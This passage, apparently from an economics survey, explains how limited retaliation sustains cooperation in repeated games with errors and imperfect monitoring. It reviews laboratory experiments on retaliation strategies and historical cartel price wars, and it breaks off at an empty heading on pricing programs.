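The continuation probability can still fall too fast to sustain cooperation. If it is 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.00000001 and so on, with the exponent doubling every round, each term of the sum is the same negative number, so the sum is minus infinity. Players can then sustain only the Nash action.

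The cooperation in the table is tiny, but players can build on it. Benoît and Krishna put a long stretch of ordinary rounds before the fading phase. The threat of losing the little cooperation at the end deters slightly larger deviations just before it, so players can cooperate slightly more there, and the threat of losing that cooperation supports still more in earlier rounds. With enough patience and a long enough ordinary stretch, the players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minimax. Kamada points out that players in a revision game can't come arbitrarily close to full cooperation. The last revisions before a deadline may be the only ones that count, whereas the late rounds of a fading game contribute little to total payoffs.

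The same reasoning applies to a game with a known last round if the players have something to divide afterwards. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, two firms that choose quantities can sustain any such payoffs if they have a penny to split at the end, because they can start with deviations worth less than a penny. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with two actions, the amount at stake must be at least as large as the whole gain from defecting, as in the payment schemes described earlier.

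Intermediate actions help only if players can punish small deviations severely. In *Escalating games*, Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018) study players who cannot do so, perhaps because a harsh response to a minor offence would look unreasonable or meet political resistance. They prove that, for such players, adding suitable intermediate levels of cooperation to any Prisoner's Dilemma can make full conflict the only equilibrium, however patient the players are.

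## When moves are made or seen with error

In the schemes so far, players who mean to cooperate always do so, and everyone sees that they did. Punishment is therefore threatened but never carried out, and making it longer does not lower anyone's payoff. If players sometimes defect by accident or mistake cooperation for defection, they have to carry out punishments that nobody deserved, and each extra round lowers their payoffs.

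### Slips of the hand

Suppose that each player in the running example, when trying to cooperate, defects by accident 2% of the time, independently of the other. Both players see every defection, but neither can tell whether the other's was deliberate. They still have to retaliate, because otherwise either could defect on purpose and claim it was an accident.

In a cooperative round, neither player slips with probability 0.98² = 0.9604, so a retaliation follows with probability α = 0.0396. The game then alternates between two states. A cooperative phase lasts 1/α rounds on average, about 25, and a punishment lasts k rounds. In the long run, the share of rounds that fall in the cooperative phase is

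(1/α)/(1/α + k) = 1/(1 + kα).

This applies to the fixed count. Under the restarting count, a slip during punishment prolongs the punishment. If slips are as common during punishment as during cooperation, the players are in the cooperative phase only when neither has slipped in the last k rounds, which has probability 0.9604ᵏ.

| Retaliation length k | Cooperative share, fixed count | Cooperative share, restarting count | Average payoff, fixed count |
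|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 9.52 |
| 3 | 89% | 89% | 8.92 |
| 10 | 72% | 67% | 7.35 |
| Permanent | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Under grim trigger, cooperation has less than a 2% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A version that forgives one deviation only postpones the collapse until the second.

### How errors weaken the threat

Slips also make cheating more attractive. An obedient player already faces retaliation with probability α, so a deliberate defection raises that probability by only 1 − α, instead of from 0 to 1 as it would without slips. The cooperation a defector forfeits is also worth less, because slips would eventually have interrupted it.

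To measure both effects, let u be a player's expected payoff in a cooperative round, slips included. In the example it is 0.9604 × 10 + 0.0196 × 13 + 0.0004 × 1, or about 9.86. Let v be the player's average payoff per round in present-value terms, starting from a cooperative round, and let S again stand for δ + δ² + … + δᵏ. A retaliation replaces v with 1 for k rounds, so it costs S(v−1). The average payoff is u minus the expected cost of retaliation:

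v = u − αS(v−1), which gives v − 1 = (u−1)/(1 + αS).

A player who defects on purpose gains about 2.90, slightly less than 3, since that player might have slipped anyway and the other player might slip too. Defecting does not pay if

2.90 ≤ (1−α)S(u−1)/(1 + αS).

This requires S to be at least 0.346, compared with 1/3 when nobody slips. The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

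| Slips per player | Least S | Least δ, one round | Least δ, permanent | Shortest retaliation at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 2 rounds |
| 2% | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.257 | 2 rounds |
| 10% | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 3 rounds |
| 30% | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.408 | none |

Rare errors hardly weaken the threat of retaliation. Frequent errors call for a longer retaliation but also make each retaliation more wasteful. At a 30% error rate, players with a discount factor (δ) of 0.3 cannot cooperate at all.

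### The best length

Levin (2006) notes in *Repeated Games II* that a longer punishment gives players less reason to cheat but wastes more. In the running example, v falls as S rises, so the best retaliation is the shortest one that still deters cheating. At δ = 0.9 with 2% slips, players average 9.55 with one round of retaliation, 9.08 with three, 8.19 with ten and 7.53 under grim trigger. Grim trigger's payoff falls towards 1 as δ approaches 1, but it is higher at δ = 0.9 because players then care mostly about the early rounds, before cooperation has collapsed.

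Even one round of retaliation is harsher than necessary at δ = 0.9, since it gives S = 0.9 and the players need only 0.346. If a public lottery spares them the retaliation after 62% of defections, the threat is just strong enough and the average rises to 9.74. That average is the same at every δ for which permanent punishment works, because the expected loss per round from a threat that is just strong enough is α/(1−α) times the gain from cheating, or 0.12, regardless of δ. More patient players can use shorter or rarer punishments, but each lost round matters more to them.

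### Mistakes before a deadline

Hao and colleagues tested forgiveness by simulating revision games, in which players revise their actions at random moments and only the last revision counts. They used the payoffs from the earlier revision-game example. Players had an average of one chance to revise per unit of time, and at each chance they made a mistake with probability 2%, 10% or 30%. The simulations compared grim trigger with retaliation fractions of 0.33, 0.6 and 0.85 in 50 games lasting up to 50 time units.

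Grim trigger's payoff fell steeply as the game got longer, while the payoff under limited retaliation stayed fairly stable. The advantage of limited retaliation grew with the error rate. Of the three fractions, the mildest, 0.33, did best at every error rate, and the harshest gave results closest to grim trigger's. A Cournot duopoly with fractions of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 showed the same pattern.

The length of the game matters so much under grim trigger because an early mistake still affects play at the deadline. Suppose the last chance to revise comes with one time unit left. A retaliation that lasts for a fraction q of the remaining time is still running then only if it began with at most 1/(1−q) units left. For the three fractions, a mistake can therefore do harm only in a window of about 0.5, 1.5 or 5.7 units just before that last chance. With a 2% error rate for each player, the chance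 of a mistake in the window is about 2%, 6% or 20%, however long the game is. Under grim trigger the window begins at the start of the game, so the chance is 86% in a game of 50 units.

However, the simulations do not show that players would be willing to follow these strategies. Hao and colleagues calculated the plans as if no errors occurred, and their equilibrium condition contains no error term. When a mistake may trigger retaliation anyway, a player loses less by deviating deliberately than in a game without errors. Their best plans use all the available deterrence, so this smaller loss leaves players with a reason to deviate. Nobody in the simulations deviates on purpose, so retaliation can only lower payoffs there, and the same plan without any retaliation would score best.

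The ranking of the three fractions may also depend on the type of plan. If nobody errs, the best continuous plans from the earlier section give players 58% of the payoff from full cooperation at q = 0.33, 69% at q = 0.6 and 74% under grim trigger. At a 2% error rate, unnecessary retaliation lowers the figure for q = 0.6 by at most about six percentage points, so that plan still yields more than the plan with q = 0.33.

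### Contrite tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat recovers badly from slips, because the alternating defections described earlier continue until another slip breaks the pattern. If players are equally likely to slip when they intend to defect and when they intend to cooperate, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of all rounds. The players then average 6 in the running example, however rare the slips are.

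Contrite tit-for-tat fixes this by tracking who is at fault. Both players start in good standing. A player defects if they are in good standing and the other is in bad standing, and cooperates otherwise. Anyone who defects when they should have cooperated falls into bad standing, and regains good standing by cooperating once. The table shows what happens if player 2 defects by mistake in round 3, with player 1's action listed first, C for cooperation and D for defection.

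| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | One round of limited retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 6 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Player 2 accepts the defection in round 4 without retaliating, so the conflict ends. This is almost the same as van Damme's penance, except that a victim who forgives at once does not become an offender.

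Contrite tit-for-tat is subgame perfect in the running example if δ ≥ 0.3, for the same reasons as one round of penance. The only additional case is when both players are in bad standing, where both should cooperate. A player who defects in that case gains 3 now and loses 10 in the next round, just as on the planned path.

With a 2% slip rate, players average 9.73 in the long run under penance, compared with 9.52 under one round of limited retaliation. Slips interrupt cooperation about equally often under both strategies, but the two players' payoffs total 13 in a round of penance and 2 in a round of mutual defection.

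Contrite tit-for-tat works only if both players agree on who defected. Suppose player 2 cooperates but player 1 mistakenly sees a defection. Player 1 punishes in the next round. Player 2 sees this as unprovoked and punishes in turn. Player 1 treats that as a new offence, and the two alternate punishments as they would under ordinary tit-for-tat.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Sometimes players see only a result that depends partly on luck, not each other's actions. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that choose their outputs in secret and observe only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm produced too much or that demand was weak.

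The firms agree on a trigger price and a length of retaliation, k. They produce the collusive quantities until the market price falls below the trigger. Then they produce the Nash quantities for k rounds, whatever the price, and afterwards return to collusion. This is the same as the fixed-count rule, except that a low price triggers retaliation instead of an observed deviation.

If Π is a firm's expected profit in a collusive round, N its Nash profit and α the chance that the price falls below the trigger, the firm's average profit has the same form as the payoff under slips:

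N + (Π − N)/(1 + αS).

A firm can raise its output by any small amount, so Green and Porter compare marginal effects. Let Π′ be the extra profit from a little more output and α′ the resulting increase in the chance of a price war. In equilibrium these must balance:

Π′ = α′S(Π − N)/(1 + αS).

The left-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the right-hand side is the added risk of a price war multiplied by its cost. Lowering the trigger price makes false alarms rarer but also makes it easier to cheat unnoticed, so the firms may need longer wars.

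In Green and Porter's numerical case, firms see the price once a week, the weekly chance of a price war is 0.025, and each war lasts ten weeks. Collusion lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms fight about once a year and collude 80% of the time. In an equilibrium of this kind, each war starts because demand is low by chance. No firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that the others have not.

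The firms fight a price war even though they know that nobody cheated, because each plays its Nash action during the war and so none can gain by stopping alone. Green and Porter add that if the firms ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risk and collusion would fail. This explains why the firms need the war, but not what keeps them from agreeing to cancel it. The renegotiation objection is especially strong here because the firms know that there was no offence to forgive.

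In earlier models of collusion, the threat of punishment worked perfectly, so an outside observer would never see one carried out. In Green and Porter's model, sudden drops in price followed by recoveries are part of a working cartel. Economists had usually read them as signs of a cartel breaking down or of an attack on a new competitor, and some had argued that regulators need not intervene in such markets. However, the model applies only when the industry is stable, the firms all see the same imperfect signal, and they cannot single out one firm for punishment.

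The firms generally do better by not colluding fully. As in the earlier Cournot example, producing slightly more than the full collusive quantity costs little profit and removes much of the temptation to cheat. In this model, that makes price wars rarer or shorter, so the firms give up some profit in normal times to save more later.

### Why patience does not remove the waste

In *Lectures 5—6*, Wolitzky (2024) uses a simpler game to show how much punishment lowers payoffs when observation is imperfect. Two partners each work or shirk. Each gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, the shirker gets 3 and the worker gets −1. They see only whether their joint project went well. Suppose it goes well with probability 0.9 if both work and 0.6 if only one does.

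Under grim trigger, the partners work until the first bad result and then shirk forever. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3, but a bad result eventually occurs even if both work. The table compares grim trigger with three rounds of retaliation, the shortest punishment that deters shirking at both discount factors.

| δ | Payoff, permanent punishment | Payoff, three rounds | Upper limit |
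|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The last column shows the highest average payoff the partners can get if both always take the same action. It equals 2 − 0.1/0.3, where 0.1 is the chance of a bad result when both work and 0.3 is how much shirking raises that chance. As with slips, this limit depends on how well the signal distinguishes cheating from bad luck, not on patience.

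Wolitzky points out that the loss arises because the partners can only punish by destroying value. A bad result reflects equally badly on both, so moving payoffs from one to the other would strengthen one partner's incentive and weaken the other's. If each partner's work had its own signal, a partner with a bad signal could instead pay the other a fine of 1/0.3, about 3.33. Shirking would save 1 but raise the chance of the fine by 0.3, so it would bring no net gain. The fines cancel out on average, and sufficiently patient partners would get the full 2. Contrite tit-for-tat is similar in that the victim receives part of what the offender loses.

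### The best form of punishment

Green and Porter fix the length of the price war in advance and have firms produce the Nash quantities during it. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, drop these restrictions and look for the best symmetric equilibrium of the same model. In the equilibrium they find, firms only ever produce two quantities, and two sets of prices determine when they switch between them.

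The firms start with the first round of the best equilibrium. After each round, the price determines whether they next play the first round of the best equilibrium or of the worst one. A price war of this kind has no fixed length, because the prices during the war determine when it ends.

Matching the severity of the punishment to how suspicious the price is is inefficient, though it may seem fairer. Pearce explains why in a 1992 passage that *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes. Milder punishments have to cover a larger range of prices, which makes it harder to tell good behaviour from bad.

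Suppose, for instance, that a firm gains 1 by cheating. If everyone obeys, the price is very low 1% of the time and fairly low 9% of the time. If someone cheats, these chances rise to 10% and 20%. Firms that punish only very low prices need a punishment that costs 1/0.09, or about 11.1, and they lose an average of 0.11 per round when everyone obeys. Firms that punish both need a punishment that costs only 5, but they use it ten times as often when everyone obeys and lose an average of 0.5 per round. So it's best to reserve the harshest credible punishment for the prices that most strongly suggest cheating, and to punish other prices only if that threat is too weak to deter it.

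Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) extended this "bang-bang" property to a general class of games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. Their method works with sets of payoffs instead of strategies. A set is self-generating if players can achieve each payoff in it by taking some action now and expecting a payoff from the same set after each possible signal, with no player able to gain by choosing a different action. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff, since the players can repeat this step in every period.

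In Levin's example of a noisy Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Suppose a good signal has probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.4 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. The players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. At δ = 0.8, their average payoff is 0.78 from a cooperative round onward and 0.22 from a round of defection onward. Each of these values is a weighted average of the current round's payoff and the same two values. The rule is an equilibrium if δ is between about 0.77 and 0.91. Above that range, players under punishment would rather cooperate, because a good signal would then be more likely and the punishment would tend to end sooner.

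### Finite memory

Levin's players need to remember only the last signal, whereas players who count punishment rounds must keep count from the start, and one disagreement can permanently disrupt it.

In the running example with k = 2, if player 1 mistakenly sees a defection in round 3, the fixed count has player 1 defect in rounds 4 and 5. Player 2 treats the round 4 defection as the first offence and defects in rounds 5 and 6. Player 1 returns to cooperation in round 6, sees player 2 defect and starts another retaliation. The players remain out of step and never both cooperate again unless another mistake happens to realign them.

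Restarting the count is enough to fix this. In round 4, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 2 sees a deviation from cooperation, and player 1 sees a deviation from punishment. Both set the count to 2, defect in rounds 5 and 6, and cooperate from round 7.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of the restarting count needs a memory of only k rounds. Players cooperate unless exactly one of them defected in one of the last k rounds. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, explain why such short memories can be enough. When one player deviates alone, the round matches neither cooperation nor punishment, so players can recognise the deviation without older records. Mailath and Morris (2006) show more generally that players whose signals differ slightly can stay coordinated if their behaviour depends only on a limited number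 of recent signals.

Turn-taking is harder to support with a short memory because a player who refuses to be exploited produces a round of mutual defection, which looks exactly like punishment. Mailath and Olszewski avoid this problem by setting aside a round at regular intervals for an announcement. The players' actions in that round show whether turn-taking or punishment should follow, so the players can forget the earlier rounds.

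If the players see only a noisy public signal, finite memory can make cooperation impossible. In *Finite Memory and Imperfect Monitoring*, Kocherlakota and Cole (2000; journal version 2005) give examples from the Prisoner's Dilemma for strategies in which both players take the same action after every history.

Wolitzky's partnership game shows how this can happen. The chance of a good result is still 0.9 if both partners work and 0.6 if one does, and it is 0.1 if neither does. If the partners do not randomise and remember only the last K results, two records that differ only in the oldest result lead to the same future, because that result drops out after one more round. The present value of seeing a good result now instead of a bad one, D, is therefore the same after both records.

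If the partners work after one of these records and shirk after the other, D must meet two conditions.

- Where both should work, a shirker gains 1 and lowers the chance of a good result by 0.3. So 0.3D must be at least 1, and D at least 3.33.
- Where both should shirk, a partner who works loses 1 and raises that chance by 0.5. So 0.5D can be at most 1, and D at most 2.

No value of D satisfies both, so the partners must do the same after either record. The oldest result therefore makes no difference, and they need to remember only K − 1 results. The same argument then applies to the next oldest result, and so on, until they remember nothing and always shirk. Yet the three-round retaliation from the table gives them 1.61 at δ = 0.9. The argument does not apply to it because the partners ignore results during the punishment and keep a count that they could not reconstruct from any limited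 record.

*How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) shows that this failure depends on the restriction to symmetric strategies, on poor signals, or on both. If the public signal is rich enough to distinguish every combination of actions statistically, patient players with finite memories can achieve nearly all the payoffs that the usual folk theorem allows. Two players can achieve any feasible payoffs that are better for both than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, except those on the boundary of the feasible set. Their strategies alternate ordinary play with phases in which the players use their actions to tell each other what should come next, so that they can forget the rest. The construction requires a public lottery, and the memory it needs grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

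## How people, firms and pricing programs retaliate

People who cooperate successfully show little of how they would retaliate, or for how long. Researchers therefore ask people to write down their strategies, add random errors that set off retaliation, study cartels that had price wars, or force a pricing program to deviate and record what follows.

### Choosing a length from a menu

*Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on punishment that lasts a fixed number of rounds. Pairs of subjects played a Prisoner's Dilemma on computers, and after each round a random draw decided whether the match continued. At first they chose their actions round by round. Later they also wrote down a plan, which they could change between matches after seeing which actions it would have led to in their place. In about the last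 15 matches, the computer played each subject's plan for them, and they kept the earnings.

In some sessions, subjects could pick a plan from a menu. One plan was to cooperate until either player defects, then defect for X rounds and start again, where the subject chose X. This is the fixed count with k = X.

Each player got 25 points if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. If both cooperated, each got 32 points in some games and 48 in others. The table compares the retaliation lengths that subjects chose with the shortest length that satisfies the length condition, where δ is the continuation probability.

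| Continuation probability | Points for mutual cooperation | Shortest sufficient k | Subjects who chose a fixed count | Their values of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 1 | 1 of 34 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 7 | 0 of 28 | – |
| 0.75 | 48 | 1 | 1 of 30 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 4 | 3 of 34 | 1, 2, 10 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 3 | 0 of 36 | – |

Another 38 subjects had a larger menu at a continuation probability of 0.9, and none of them chose to retaliate for a fixed number of rounds either. In total, 5 of the 200 subjects did so. Two of those five chose a retaliation too short to deter a selfish partner, and one chose 12 rounds when one was enough.

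Six of the 200 chose another form of one-round retaliation, called win-stay, lose-shift or perfect tit-for-tat. This rule cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. After a lone defection, two players who use it both defect once and then cooperate again. Five of the six were in games that paid 32 points for cooperation. In those games, a defector gains 18 points and loses only 7 per round of punishment, so one round is not enough to deter defection.

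The most popular plans were permanent defection, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Counting is probably rare partly because most people prefer plans with a short memory. Even at a continuation probability of 0.95, where matches lasted about 23 rounds on average, 75% of subjects chose a plan that depends on at most the last round, or one equivalent to it, and almost 92% chose one that depends on at most the last two.

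A plan that depends only on the previous round and does not randomise can't produce a retaliation of two, three or ten rounds of mutual defection. After a round in which both players defected, it must prescribe either cooperation, which ends the retaliation after one round, or defection, which makes it permanent. Intermediate lengths, which are recommended in theory for many games, require a longer memory or a counter.

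People responded to longer games by making permanent punishment harder to trigger. When Dal Bó and Fréchette raised the continuation probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the share of subjects who chose grim trigger fell from 21% to 6%, although a difference this large could be chance in groups of 34 and 36. The share who chose a milder version, which defects permanently only after two consecutive rounds with a defection, rose from 6% to 14%.

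Subgame perfection also describes their choices poorly. At 0.95, 72% chose plans that do not belong to any subgame perfect equilibrium in which both players use the same plan without randomising. Tit-for-tat, which a quarter of them chose, is the main example. But 53% chose plans that meet the weaker requirement of Nash equilibrium.

### Errors make people slower to retaliate

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied retaliation by adding errors to a repeated game. The 384 subjects played matches that continued after each round with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated paid 2 units and gave the other player between 3 and 8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Subjects were told when their own choices were reversed, but they could not tell whether the other player's defection was deliberate.

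The method from the previous section gives the shortest fixed-length retaliation that would deter cheating in these games. When both players try to cooperate, there is a 23% chance that an error in a given round will trigger retaliation. A deliberate defection raises the chance of retaliation to 89% and is worth 1.5 units on average. The table compares the result with what the subjects did in their last four matches.

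| Benefit divided by cost | Shortest sufficient k | Cooperation in all rounds | Return to cooperation after punishing | Estimated share of lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 32% | 15% | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 49% | 18% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 61% | 33% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 59% | 32% | 63% |

The fourth column gives the share of players who cooperated again after defecting in the previous round. It includes only players who started by cooperating and whose partner defected while they were cooperating. The share was higher in the two games where one or two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter defection. That fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence that people retaliate only as long as deterrence requires, since a higher benefit also gives players more reason to try cooperation again.

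People often let a first offence pass. In the three games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, when two players had cooperated until one defected, the other kept cooperating in about two thirds of cases. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the defection was an error. When there were no errors and the benefit was at its highest, the other player kept cooperating in 42% of cases.

Players were also less forgiving when there were no errors. They returned to cooperation after punishing in 19% of cases, compared with 32% when the error rate was 1/8 and 47% when it was 1/16. Fudenberg and colleagues did not expect players to be more forgiving at 1/16 than at 1/8, and did not settle on an explanation.

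The common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three rounds with a defection before punishing. These subjects mainly changed what they counted as a deviation. Neither punishing for a fixed two rounds nor win-stay, lose-shift had a detectable share in any game.

Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of these games, because a player can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Yet where cooperation could be an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, because few subjects seem to have discovered how to exploit tit-for-two-tats. A project that repeated the experiment in 2016 found a significant effect in the same direction, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

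### What estimated strategies can reveal

Fudenberg and colleagues inferred strategies from subjects' choices instead of asking for plans. They listed 20 candidate strategies, assumed that each subject follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and calculated which shares of subjects using each strategy make the observed choices most likely. Tests on simulated players suggest that this method finds strategies used by at least 5% of subjects but may miss rarer ones. It could easily miss the fixed-count strategy, which only 2.5% of the subjects given a menu chose.

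The longest fixed-length punishment on the list of candidate strategies was two rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that subjects who punish for longer and then forgive may therefore be classified as using grim trigger. Adding longer punishments to the list would help only a little, because many matches end before the subject would return to cooperation. With a continuation probability of 7/8, a match lasts long enough to show that return after 67% of two-round punishments, 45% of five-round ones and 23% of ten-round ones.

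If two players cooperate throughout, their choices don't reveal how either would punish. Dal Bó and Fréchette could measure the resulting error because they had both the plans and the choices of the same subjects. In the game with a continuation probability of 0.75 and 48 points for cooperation, 36% of the plans were tit-for-tat and 41% were grim trigger, but the estimates from choices were 13% and 56%. At 0.9, where longer matches provide more choices to observe, the estimated share of tit-for-tat matched the share in the plans exactly.

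Researchers who test the wrong list of candidate strategies can also miss how retaliation ends. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, reanalysed four experiments and found that most subjects seem to randomise in games where a strategy called semi-grim is an equilibrium. Under semi-grim, a player almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation, rarely cooperates after mutual defection, and cooperates with an intermediate probability when only one player defected, regardless of which one.

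In one of the games, subjects cooperated 93% of the time after mutual cooperation, 44% after only the other player had defected, 51% after only they had defected, and 12% after mutual defection. A player following tit-for-tat would always defect in the second case and always cooperate in the third.

Retaliation under such a strategy has no set length. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after a lone defection and 0.1 after mutual defection, which is close to one version that Breitmoser describes. After a lone defection, both cooperate in the next round a quarter of the time, but they take 8.8 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation because mutual defection usually lasts a while once it starts. In the other version, the probabilities are about 1, 0.3 and 0, and the players return to mutual cooperation after a lone defection only 16% of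 the time.

The plans from the menu do not settle whether Breitmoser is right, because the menu had no option to randomise after a defection. Group averages are also weak evidence, because a group that mixes tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation also cooperates at intermediate rates after a single defection, even though nobody in it randomises. Breitmoser's case therefore depends on classifying individuals, which is limited by the same shortage of informative rounds.

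### Playing against a partner that never forgives

Some returns to cooperation are mistakes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a computer and told them it used grim trigger. Mutual cooperation paid 75, mutual defection 30 and lone defection 120, so a selfish player should cooperate throughout if the continuation probability is above 0.5 and defect throughout if it is below. Each subject played 24 matches, four at each of six continuation probabilities.

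Subjects responded strongly to the prospect of permanent retaliation. In the first round, 9.5% cooperated when the continuation probability was 0.1, and 76% did when it was 0.7. But 52% of subjects cooperated at least once after they had defected in the same match. This was a mistake because the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the match, so cooperating only lowered the subject's own payoff. About a quarter of subjects did this in three or more matches. Those who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning did it less often.

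If the partner had been human, a researcher might have classified the same move as forgiveness or an offer of peace. Duffy and colleagues also found that many subjects cooperated at first and defected later, though nothing in the game had changed. Subjects with better test scores did this more often. The subjects who switched may have been guessing which round would be the last. With a human partner, their defection might have looked like punishment.

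### How harshly people punish

Sellers who set prices can choose how severely to punish a rival in a single round, unlike players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with two actions. In *Punishment strategies in repeated games*, Wright (2013) had 100 pairs of people compete on price over the internet, with several days for each decision and a random end to the game. Occasionally they entered a strategy for the next round instead of a price, stating how they would respond to each price the other might set.

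Between 90% and 95% of sellers punished less harshly in their first response than grim trigger would, and they responded more strongly to larger deviations. Those who used tit-for-tat went on to earn the most, even after Wright controlled for their earlier earnings. These sellers did well with milder, graduated responses, although Abreu's penal codes don't require punishment to increase with the size of the deviation.

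The strategies covered only one round ahead, so they show how retaliation began but not how long it would have lasted. A player can punish mildly for many rounds or harshly for one.

### Retaliation close to a deadline

In experiments with separate rounds and a known end, people do not defect from the start, despite the logic of backward induction. With experience, though, they learn to start defecting earlier. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, found that people learned to start defecting later when the end was known but retaliation could follow within a fraction of a second.

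The 240 subjects played 23 matches each and could switch between cooperating and defecting six or seven times a second. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 token a second, and mutual defection paid nothing. If only one player defected, the defector gained 2 tokens a second and the other player lost 2. Some matches ended at a known time and others at a random time.

In 60-second matches, subjects cooperated about two thirds of the time, whether the end was known or random. In 20-second matches, they cooperated 63% of the time when the end was known, but only 52% when the match ended at random after 20 seconds on average. When the end was known, cooperation fell sharply in the last few seconds, and experienced subjects waited longer before this final defection.

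The payoffs help to explain why a known end reduced cooperation so little. If the other player retaliates after one second, the best time to defect is one second before the end, which gains a single token in a match where cooperation is worth 60. Defecting two seconds before the end gains nothing, because a second of retaliation cancels a second of advantage. If both players reason this way, each should defect slightly before the other, so the unravelling argument still applies in principle. But each step gains very little, which is the situation Radner's ε-equilibrium describes.

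Bigoni and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation in matches that end at random to how people learn. The earnings of defectors and conditional cooperators differ greatly between 2-second and 50-second matches, so when the length varies unpredictably, subjects take longer to notice that cooperation earns more. Unlike players in a revision game, these subjects earned money every second.

### Price wars in cartels

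Data from markets cover longer relationships and much larger sums, but researchers can't set the payoffs or observe the firms' strategies. The best-studied case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that carried grain and other freight from Chicago towards the east coast in the 1880s. No federal antitrust law prohibited such cartels until the Sherman Act of 1890.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads switched between collusive and noncooperative pricing, as they would under the Green–Porter theory of price wars. He rejected the alternative that prices moved only because demand and costs did, so the data contain periods of low prices that ordinary market conditions do not explain.

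This result shows that price wars occurred and ended, but not what started them. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared the Green–Porter theory with one by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which firms must hold down their prices when demand is high because undercutting is most tempting then. The estimates gave some support to Green and Porter's theory. Ellison also examined whether railroads had secretly cut prices, which no firm does in the Green–Porter model.

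A later study of the same cartel, Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (2009), suggests that unexpected shocks in commodity markets, rather than predictable cycles in demand, set off its price wars. To separate the two, they measured what traders had expected at the time using weekly spot and futures prices in Chicago and New York, as they explain in the published version, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013).

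If an unexpected shock started a price war, the railroads retaliated even though no one had cheated, but they may still have been following their strategy.

This evidence does not establish that the railroads ended price wars after a set number of weeks. They may instead have ended them in response to prices during the war, as in the optimal scheme of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the chance of peace next week depends on how long the war has lasted or on recent prices. That test requires many wars under one unchanged agreement, which a single cartel over six years hardly provides.

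American bromine producers colluded for most of the period from 1885 to 1914, interrupted by price wars. They explicitly threatened such wars, and their letters show that these threats influenced decisions to cooperate. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, compared the wars with the models of Green and Porter and of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, and found that they were generally milder than those in the second model.

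The price wars also had different causes. Levenstein reports that those that arose because firms could not monitor one another were short and mild. The severe ones were a form of bargaining, with some firms trying to force the others into a new agreement that divided the profits differently. Such a war is not limited retaliation, even if it ends, because the firms that start it do not want to return to the old agreement.

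Averaging the length of all the price wars in an industry's price data would overstate how long retaliation lasted, because the average would include long negotiations as well as the short punishments that held the cartel together.

Sugar refiners in the United States relied more on talk than on price wars. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of the weekly meetings of the refiners' trade association, the Sugar Institute. The refiners agreed on uniform business practices, which made price cuts easier to see, but did not fix prices or output.

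At the meetings, the refiners interpreted the agreement, judged whether a firm had cheated, and explained actions that others might have mistaken for cheating. Some firms did cheat, although the simplest theories predict that none will. The cheating set off only limited retaliation, partly because of the refiners' contracts with selling agents.

The meetings helped firms decide when to retaliate, which firms in the models do by watching for prices below a trigger level. A firm that can ask its rivals about a suspicious discount does not have to start a price war each time it sees one, so it avoids many of the mistaken retaliations that the railroads may have suffered. The drawback for the firms is that meetings leave a written record, from which economists and courts can learn what they did.

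### Pricing programs that learn

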